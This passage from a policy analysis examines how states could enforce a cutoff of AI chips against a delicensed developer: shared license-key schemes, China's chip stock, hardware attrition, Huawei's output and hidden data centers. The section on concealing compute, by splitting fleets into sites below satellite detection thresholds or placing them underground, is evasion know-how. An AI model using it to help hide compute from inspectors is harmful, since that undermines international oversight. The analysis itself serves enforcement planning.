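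By December 4, 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill but had not yet done so. In July, senators had moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense act, and Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive then helped the bills advance. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus (The Korea Times, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Faisal confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of the three bills that the last holdout cleared on December 3. Negotiators had yet to release the final text, which might differ from the committee's.

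Nvidia had changed its position by then, at least on tracking. On November 30 it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets them verify their chips' identity and location for American export-control audits. The software covers a little over 100,000 processors, about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Nvidia has not given a starting date or said what happens to companies that decline. Requiring some customers to verify where their chips are is a much smaller step than agreeing to switch the chips off.

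### Sharing control of the keys

If Nvidia issued the license keys under American law, every country with keyed chips would be exposed to American policy on matters unrelated to AI safety. The reversals over the H200 would worry even a friendly government, because they showed the United States treating access to chips as something to bargain with.

Several jurisdictions could issue the keys together instead. Suppose the five issuers are the developer's own government and four others. Each has its own secret number for signing, and every chip stores the five matching public numbers. The rules set how many issuers must refuse to sign before a chip's key lapses. If three must refuse, any three signatures keep the chip running.

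If one issuer's refusal is enough to block renewal of the keys, any issuer can shut down a rival's industry over a trade quarrel, but if all five must refuse, the developer's government can renew the keys by itself.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that each of the four outside governments refuses to sign in 80 percent of cases where a revocation is justified and 10 percent of cases where it isn't, and that they decide independently. The developer's government and any firm ally always sign. The column for wrongful shutdowns assumes that the developer's government has no firm allies.

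| Refusals needed | Signatures that keep chips running | Wrongful shutdown, per unjustified dispute | Justified shutdown, no ally | Justified shutdown, one ally | Justified shutdown, two allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 34% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 4 | 5% | 97% | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.01% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only a threshold of two or three refusals looks tolerable. If two were enough, the regime could act more often than not, even against a government with two firm allies. But each unjustified dispute would carry a 5 percent risk of a wrongful shutdown. Over ten such disputes, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 42 percent, compared with 4 percent if three refusals were needed. Governments also tend to vote in blocs. If two of the four always decided together, the risk per dispute under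 the two-refusal rule would roughly double, to 11 percent. Requiring three refusals, however, would protect a government with two firm allies from any revocation, even a well-founded one.

Barring the accused government from voting would not help much, because the same number of outsiders would still have to refuse. The choice of issuers matters more. If a large power and two of its close allies held three of the five seats, they could together block any cutoff, since it takes three refusals and only two other issuers would remain.

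The choice of how many refusals should stop a chip also has to account for outages and theft. An issuer whose systems go down cannot sign, so the chip would treat an outage as a refusal. If one refusal were enough, a single long outage would stop every keyed chip in the world. If three were required, the chips would keep running with two issuers offline, but the developer's government would need only two other signatures and could try to steal the secrets used to produce them. If two refusals were required, it would have to steal three.

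Shared keys would also require shared control of the firmware. In the simplest design, the chip's public numbers are in firmware that only the manufacturer can sign. Nvidia, or a government able to compel it, could then replace all five numbers with its own. To prevent this, the issuers would need either a rule that such an update also requires several signatures or a chip with the numbers built into its circuits. China would want to inspect either arrangement closely, and Nvidia would be reluctant to show China how the chips work.

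### Exposing everyone equally

A government might find license keys easier to accept if the other members' chips also depended on them. An issuer that withheld keys for a bad reason could then expect others to withhold keys in return, which should discourage frivolous refusals. But the threat of retaliation would also discourage justified refusals, especially against a large state.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that are exported or change hands in a foreign country, but not chips sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's new tracking requirement exempts American cloud companies. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States wants controls it does not intend to accept for itself.

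Even under identical rules, some members would risk more than others. If only Nvidia's chips needed keys, an American developer might lose the use of all its chips, while a Chinese one could continue on Huawei's. Requiring keys for Huawei's chips too would make the risks more equal, but outsiders would then need access to Chinese factories to check that every chip had the lock before it left. A state without a chip industry would have nothing to fall back on.

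### Keys as the price of better chips

Suppliers could offer a government better chips on condition that it accepts license keys. Suppose that for the same money the government can buy either keyed chips or unkeyed ones with 40 percent of the computing power, and that both last five years. At the start of each year there is some chance that the issuers will shut down the keyed chips for good. The keyed chips deliver more computing on average unless that chance is above about 29 percent a year. A government that plans to obey the rules might put the chance at 2 percent and expect 94 percent of the computing the keyed chips would deliver if never shut down, while one that plans to break the rules next year would choose the unkeyed chips.

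The calculation treats all computing as equally valuable, which probably makes keys look too attractive. Governments care most about having computing power in a crisis, which is when a shutdown is most likely.

Buyers have already accepted tracking in exchange for access. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, worried about delays and about "vilifying an entire region". Rudometkin would still install the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. This is modest evidence of what a state would accept, because a sales executive doesn't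 have to supply a military and tracking software doesn't switch chips off.

The offer also works only if the supplier is allowed to sell the chips. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills joining the defense act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would remove the best inducement the United States could offer China, even if Beijing were willing to discuss keys.

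An international regime could make keyed chips a condition of every developer license. A government that refused them would get no licensed developers and no new chips. This would be hard on a state with honest objections, such as a fear of American pressure over trade. But the confrontation would come earlier, when the developer had fewer chips. If the hypothetical developer's government had refused two years before the dispute, and could not replace two deliveries of 60,000 chips each, the developer would have 120,000 fewer chips to train its next model.

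### Which states might accept

States that depend on imported chips are the most likely to accept license keys, because they would otherwise have few chips or none. Malaysia already accepts American conditions on resale and on foreign customers. Outsiders can cut off such a state's supply of new chips fairly easily, so keys would mainly give them power over the chips it already has.

American allies with advanced industries, such as Japan and South Korea, have more to bargain with. They could plausibly accept keys in return for a role in issuing them. South Korea, for example, could make that role a condition of supplying memory.

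China would almost certainly refuse keys issued only by the United States, given its reaction to the H20. A system with several issuers, a Chinese vote and the same locks on American chips would remove China's most obvious objections. China might then put keyed chips in commercial data centers but train its most sensitive models on its own chips, which would leave the licensing regime with little control over a state-backed developer.

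The United States has the least reason to accept keys that foreigners could withhold, since it has the most compute to lose and its companies design the chips. To accept them, it would have to believe that binding China was worth exposing its own developers to a shutoff. Congress has so far kept even location checks off chips used in the United States.

These governments would probably be easier to persuade before anyone had accused their developers, while each could still expect to be among the enforcing states. The offer of better chips will also lose value as more countries learn to make them. Ansari warns that the window in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is narrowing, and may close by the time controls inside chips are developed and widely used.

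## How long would chips already in hand keep a developer going?

Today's AI chips run without license keys, so the hypothetical developer's 100,000 domestic chips would keep working after a revocation. Outsiders could refuse to repair them or update their software, then wait for them to wear out. But the government could give the developer other companies' chips, so the wait would depend on the national stock as well as the developer's own.

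### How many AI chips China owns

ChinaTalk adds up Chinese compute by source and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (a companion article gives the same count as 2.7 million). Chinese companies rent slightly more than 1 million of these abroad and would lose them in a cloud cutoff. The other 1.8 million or so belong to owners in China.

| Source of the chips | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
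|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD report their sales. Huawei made more than three quarters of the total for Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk uses each chip's specifications to convert it to a common unit, and is unsure whether the Chinese chips perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest.

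Epoch AI's figures lead to a similar total. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put China's share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the version that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI later put at 660,000, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000. Adding both brings the total to almost 2 million. The agreement is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI. Their estimates differ mainly on smuggling.

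ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. Serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock, or about 431,000 if, as Corvino assumed, the chips are busy 55 percent of the time. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. That implies a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The total would be 1.9 million if the share in use were 30 percent, and 5.6 million if it were 10 percent.

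This check is weak because the minimum already allows for idle chips, and dividing it by 20 percent allows for them again. Averaged over the year, training uses about 270,000 H100-equivalents at any moment, and dividing that number by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. The method also cannot distinguish owned chips from rented ones. The minimum is probably its most useful result, because it makes a total much below half a million implausible.

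Two million is therefore a reasonable round figure for the chips inside China at the end of 2025, and there are probably more now. The rental estimates discussed earlier imply about 2.3 million by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's customs data, China's share of the compute added since 2022 was about 10 percent. If that share held while the world total more than doubled, China would have over 4 million chips, but Epoch AI had earlier found that China's share was falling.

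An American developer could draw on far more. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design. In a state with no chip industry, many of the chips may belong to foreign cloud companies. The government could seize them, but the owners would immediately stop maintaining them.

### What ends when the makers withdraw support

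The developer would first lose access to repairs. When a processor fails under warranty, the maker normally fixes or replaces it. Many AI servers hold eight processors that work as a unit, so one failure can idle the other seven until a spare arrives.

The owner can get spares by stripping broken servers. Suppose 1,000 eight-processor servers each have one dead processor. Technicians strip 125 of them for 875 good processors and use these to repair the other 875 servers. All 7,000 working processors are then back in use. The parts must be identical, so this works better for a large fleet of one model than for a small mixed one. But high-bandwidth memory is bonded into the same package as the processor, so a fault in either usually means throwing both away.

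Fans, power supplies, pumps and cables also fail. China's electronics industry can make these, and most other countries can import them because export controls rarely cover such ordinary goods.

Software support would end too, but the installed versions would keep working. A driver, the program through which an operating system uses a chip, can run for years if the owner leaves the rest of the software alone. But its bugs would remain, and new training software may need a newer driver. A company able to build frontier models can write much of the missing software itself, though its engineers would then have less time to work on the models.

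Firmware is harder to replace. Neither the developer nor its government could install its own version without first breaking secure boot. Until then, any faults the firmware had on the day of the cutoff would remain. But a chip that no longer receives updates also cannot receive a lock, which protects the developer.

Going without security updates would matter more to this developer than to an ordinary company, because researchers would keep publishing flaws in the old software and the enforcing states might use them for sabotage. The developer could disconnect its training cluster from the internet, but not the machines that serve the public.

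In China, a withdrawal of foreign support would affect only some of the chips. By ChinaTalk's count, half of the compute owned there comes from Chinese makers, which would continue to support it. Another quarter is smuggled, and Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips anyway. Only the quarter that companies bought legally would lose support, and nearly half of that is in H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them.

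Smuggled chips also provide the best evidence of how well a fleet runs without the manufacturer's support. Buyers have paid perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for them, according to Epoch AI, so they evidently expect to keep them running. They may be hiring local engineers for repairs or accepting the loss of chips that fail. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how easily outside engineers can fix Nvidia hardware and how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters. Their usability in clusters matters for training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and one fault can interrupt them all.

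Losing support would affect a state with no chip industry sooner, since it has fewer engineers and fewer broken machines to take apart. It would probably need technicians from a friendly country. The loss would hardly affect an American developer, because Nvidia and Google would still be nearby.

### How fast the stock would shrink

Estimates of how long AI chips last are vague. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives "several years", calls the exact figures controversial, and does not subtract retired chips from its totals. ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips either. The Institute for Progress notes that earlier generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. But companies usually retire chips because better ones are on sale. A developer that cannot buy better ones has good reason to run its old ones until they fail, so four years likely underestimates how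 long they could be useful to it.

The loss rates in the next table, 5 and 10 percent a year, are assumptions. The table starts with 2 million H100-equivalents in China and 20 million worldwide, and assumes that China adds none. The world total grows at the latest rate from Epoch AI's Jason Li, whose *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

| Years after the cutoff | Left at 5% loss | Left at 10% loss | World total | Share of world at 5% loss | Share of world at 10% loss |
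|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 million | 2.00 million | 20 million | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.90 million | 1.80 million | 52 million | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.81 million | 1.62 million | 135 million | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.71 million | 1.46 million | 352 million | 0.5% | 0.4% |

After three years, most of the developer's chips still work, but their share of the world's compute has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The drop is almost entirely due to everyone else buying more chips. Even if none of the developer's chips failed, its share would still fall to 0.6 percent.

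Growth may slow. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the world total grew by only 50 percent a year, it would reach 68 million after three years, and the Chinese stock, with 5 percent losses, would be 2.5 percent of it.

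States that want to keep the developer behind its licensed competitors could therefore be fairly satisfied as long as the cutoff holds, but states that fear what the developer can do with the chips it already has would see almost no improvement for years.

Losses may also speed up over time rather than stay constant, because chips tend to fail more often as they age and China's are young. About three quarters of the owned compute in ChinaTalk's count is smuggled chips, Huawei chips and H20s, nearly all of which arrived in 2024 or later. If every chip lasted exactly five years, China would lose at most a quarter of its stock before 2029 and most of the rest within the following two years. The enforcing states would see little effect at first and might give up too early.

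The hypothetical developer's own 100,000 chips would shrink to about 86,000 after three years at annual losses of 5 percent, or 73,000 at 10 percent. The illustrative run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which would take 3.2 years if no chips failed, would take 3.5 years at the lower rate and 3.9 at the higher. The run would become impossible only if losses exceeded roughly 27 percent a year, because the fleet would then wear out before finishing it. Nothing suggests that chips fail that fast, even without the manufacturer's support.

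### What 100,000 chips could train

The work a fleet can do in a training run is

operations = chips × rated operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually achieve. They lose the rest waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. An H100 is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, the developer's domestic fleet could perform

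100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

in that time. This is more cautious than the earlier examples, which assumed 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed. Those assumptions would give about 8.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The hypothetical developer could match it in about 145 days on the cautious assumptions. Newer models may have used more compute, but their developers may not have disclosed enough for anyone to estimate it. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use almost ten times as much, near 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the developer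 would need four years to complete one.

In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 became the world's largest AI data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same number the hypothetical developer has at home. The record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. So the developer would have the hardware a leading company had two years ago, but it could run today's algorithms on it.

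Smaller models are well within its reach. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that counts as one H100-equivalent. A stock of 100,000 such chips could do that in 28 hours. Corvino suspects that Chinese developers understate these numbers and multiplies DeepSeek's by 1.5, which adds only 14 hours.

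### Pooling scattered chips for one developer

A government could shorten the larger runs by giving its developer more chips. Doubling the fleet to 200,000 would halve the time. In China, the extra 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 5 percent of the owned stock, though getting them into one cluster would be harder than finding them.

China has few very large AI data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) places only three of the world's top 60 there. One of the country's largest is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has up to 286 megawatts for AI computing, but only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site.

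A site like Horinger would have enough electricity to power 100,000 H100s almost three times over, at 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips. The government could move the chips there in 12,500 eight-chip servers, or about 500 truckloads at 25 servers to a truck. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that new hardware can take weeks or months to start running after delivery, and a cluster assembled from other people's machines would presumably take longer. Even so, a delay of a few months would be short compared with a training run of several years.

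The mix of chips is a bigger problem. In most large training runs the chips exchange results constantly, so the slowest ones hold up the others. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips also need different software. The government would do best to pool chips of a single model. The table shows what that would take, using ChinaTalk's estimates of how many chips of each model are in China.

| Chip | Number in China | Chips needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents | Share of all such chips in China |
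|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 100,000 | 86% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 130,000 | 20% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 297,000 | 50% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,500,000 | 669,000 | 45% |

Taking nearly every H800 in the country would antagonize every other AI company, and connecting 669,000 H20s for one run looks hopeless. The Ascend 910C is the most practical choice if it performs as specified. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be better still. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the smuggled stock is about 450,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's is 660,000, but the true number could be far lower or higher. Nobody outside China knows who has these chips or how many are in one place.

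A government might prefer to leave chips where they are and link the sites. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li Xuanmin, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a national network that will connect China's scattered computing facilities under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Such a network could easily send separate jobs to whichever site has room, but spreading a single training run across sites is much more demanding.

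Suppose each site trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, and the sites combine their changes at intervals. With 16-bit numbers, each exchange involves about 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites combine their changes after every step, they spend 94 percent of their time waiting. If they do so only once every 500 steps, they spend about 3 percent of their time waiting, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and the developer may need extra training to make up for it. Koopmanschap and Barten count training over slow connections among the trends that will make compute limits harder to enforce.

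The simplest way to pool compute is to move work instead of chips. Other companies could serve the developer's customers on scattered H20s, leaving its best cluster free for training. Corvino assumes that China's training clusters are active for only about four months a year. If so, a government could lend the developer other companies' clusters when they are idle, with little disruption. But the four-month figure is a guess, and busy companies would probably dispute it.

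Pooling chips would be physically easier for an American government, since the country's five biggest cloud and internet companies already run enormous clusters. The difficulty would be political, because those companies' customers and shareholders would object to giving up capacity for a rival that had lost its developer license.

### When a data center becomes hard to find

A government might hide its data centers if it were only pretending to close the developer, or if it expected sabotage. Otherwise, a government that openly defies the regime has no need to hide them. Hidden sites would also leave the enforcing states unsure how large a stock of chips they were waiting out.

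Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They rely on results from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included only four of these smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be better at finding small sites.

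The explanation is convincing, however, because large sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, so it usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of big towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

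Electricity records could also expose a site, since data centers draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much power. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government protecting its developer would refuse. That government could also keep out surveillance aircraft, so investigators would rely mostly on satellites, which don't need anyone's permission.

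These thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide. A determined government could put chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Their very rough upper limit is the number of chips worldwide that nobody can trace to an owner, which is on the order of a million. Smuggled chips would suit a hidden site especially well because their buyers have already taken steps to conceal them.

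At 40 percent utilization, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, but it would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three days. Enforcers can tolerate sites of this size if they only aim to prevent the next generation of models, at least until better algorithms or better links between sites make them more useful. They can't tolerate even one undetected site if they aim to halt all the developer's work.

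The hypothetical developer could also split its 100,000 chips among 20 buildings of 5,000 each, all too small for satellites to detect reliably. Inspectors would have counted the chips while the developer was still licensed, so they would at least know how many were missing. Each extra building also needs a power contract, as well as technicians and guards who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs partly for this reason, though smaller sites have fewer employees who could come forward.

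## How much computing could the state produce for itself?

If a developer's country makes AI chips, the government can order the local manufacturer to supply the developer first as its existing chips wear out. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to a study Epoch AI published in September. The hypothetical developer expected 60,000 a year from foreign suppliers, so 7 percent of Huawei's output would replace that supply.

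However, more than two fifths of that output relies on foreign memory, most of which comes from a stockpile that is about to run out. Whether China could supply a developer through a long cutoff depends on what its factories can make from Chinese parts and how long the foreign machines in those factories keep working.

### What it takes to make an AI chip

A chip factory uses light to print a pattern on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, etches away or adds material, and repeats the cycle dozens of times. It then cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory.

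The best printing (lithography) machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China has none of the EUV machines made by ASML. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most useful of these are immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, so one exposure cannot print the finest features. SMIC therefore exposes the most critical layers two to four times. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

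SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about that far behind until at least 2030.

Defects are another limit. A single one can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. In a simple model,

share of working dies = e<sup>−(defects per unit of area × die area)</sup>

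In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of the 137 mm² phone chips made work. At the same defect density, the formula gives 18 percent for a 665 mm² die, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 35 percent for a 400 mm² die, the size in the newer Ascend 950. The smaller die roughly doubles the working silicon from each wafer, which is probably why Huawei chose it.

Even with such losses, China can make more logic dies than it can use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend dies, it could make tens of millions a year.

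High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. Its stacked dies need thousands of vertical connections between them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory in volume but has only begun to make HBM in quantity. A smaller company, XMC, also makes some HBM.

China is strong in the next stage, packaging, because foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Large AI packages are still risky to make, since one bad connection can waste several good dies and all the memory beside them.

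The finished chips also need software, and Huawei's CANN is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, which a developer under a cutoff might not be able to do.

### Where Huawei's 2026 chips come from

Because memory limits production, Epoch AI worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips it could make with it. It then converted the chips to H100-equivalents by their rated speed, counting an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100s and a 910C as about 0.8. The last column shows the results.

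| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's output comes to 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output is a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

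The estimate of Huawei's total chip shipments is more reliable than the breakdown by model, because the Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. But the figure for the 950PR, which makes up half the estimate, comes from a press report about Huawei's plans and assumes that Huawei meets them. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) highly speculative. It looked for unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, assumed that the excess revenue came from smuggled HBM, and divided it by a price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the amount smuggled.

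Most of the stockpile reached China during a grace period. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Patel and colleagues found that between those dates Samsung shipped China 7 million of the roughly 13 million stacks that Chinese companies obtained in all.

Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. Production through 2025 would have needed about 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million. A 910C takes eight stacks and Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails, so the remainder is enough for 280,000 chips. HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpiled memory, which left enough for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the whole reserve in 2026.

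By the same arithmetic, the 7 million stacks from the grace period could support 700,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the hypothetical developer would normally receive in nine years. A cutoff could lose most of its effect if the enforcing states announced it a month in advance.

Huawei also stockpiled foreign logic dies, using a front company to get more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. These supported most of its production in 2024 and 2025, and Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by the middle of 2026. Running out of them matters less than running out of the HBM, because SMIC can now make enough dies to replace them.

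Without foreign memory, Huawei's output this year would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, with only 120,000 coming from chips that have HBM. The other 380,000 would come from 950PRs, whose memory moves data at half the speed of a 910C's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference when a model reads its input, where slow memory matters less. A developer under a cutoff could still use these chips to serve its users.

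### What Chinese factories could make by 2030

Epoch AI also projected what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It started from estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei will get all of XMC's HBM, and that its share of CXMT's will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese companies compete for it. It assumed that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

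On these assumptions, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. The projection is uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing as Huawei.

The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. If China's memory makers processed 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and used 30 percent of them for HBM, they would be using 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Epoch AI calls this an optimistic, back-of-the-envelope calculation. Other forecasts put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would lower the estimate to roughly 8 to 13 million.

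Even the lower result would be several times the total compute now in China. A cutoff that caused a severe shortage in 2027 might therefore cause only a mild one in 2030, although Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia.

### Reasons the projections could be too low

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its chip output to fall in 2026 unless smuggling continued, because CXMT could make only enough high-bandwidth memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Their estimate of CXMT's production looks about right, but Huawei's output will nearly double because it put slower memory into half its chips. Patel and colleagues had mentioned that option but considered it unsuitable for leading models.

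The 2028 projection excludes this slower memory. Huawei's published plans also drop it, but a country under a full cutoff could keep using it. Smuggling would also add to the total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers that implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

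China also has other AI chip designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. If they used memory as efficiently as Huawei, their share of Chinese HBM would raise national output in 2028 from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 1.5 million. They depend on the same memory makers as Huawei, so any further growth in their output would mostly displace Huawei's.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips, and any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due by the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192. One SuperPoD would provide about as much computing power as 4,100 H100s, so 24 of them would match the hypothetical developer's fleet at home. But data traveling between distant chips must pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how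 much this slows a large training run.

Better software could further increase the state's computing power, even without new chips. On one Nvidia system, switching between two programs for running models changed the output almost fivefold. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix faults in CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips. Until they do, Huawei's rated speeds probably overstate the chips' actual performance, so the estimates could also be too high.

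Huawei's most ambitious plan is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports a 54 percent rise in density for its 2026 phone chip. AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger and hotter. At the defect density in the earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks of 800 mm² dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. China can import most of the bonding machines it needs because export controls do not cover them.

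### How much one developer would need

Huawei makes only a few percent of what Nvidia does, but that hardly matters for a single developer. The next table uses the illustrative training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations again. It assumes that the developer still has its 100,000 H100-equivalents at home, has lost its rented chips, and receives domestic chips at a steady rate.

| Domestic supply per year (H100-equivalents) | What the government would have to divert | Time for the run |
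|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 38 months |
| 60,000 | 7% of Huawei's 2026 output | 24 months |
| 120,000 | As much as all the 2026 chips with Chinese HBM | 19 months |
| 500,000 | Half of Huawei's projected 2028 output | 11 months |

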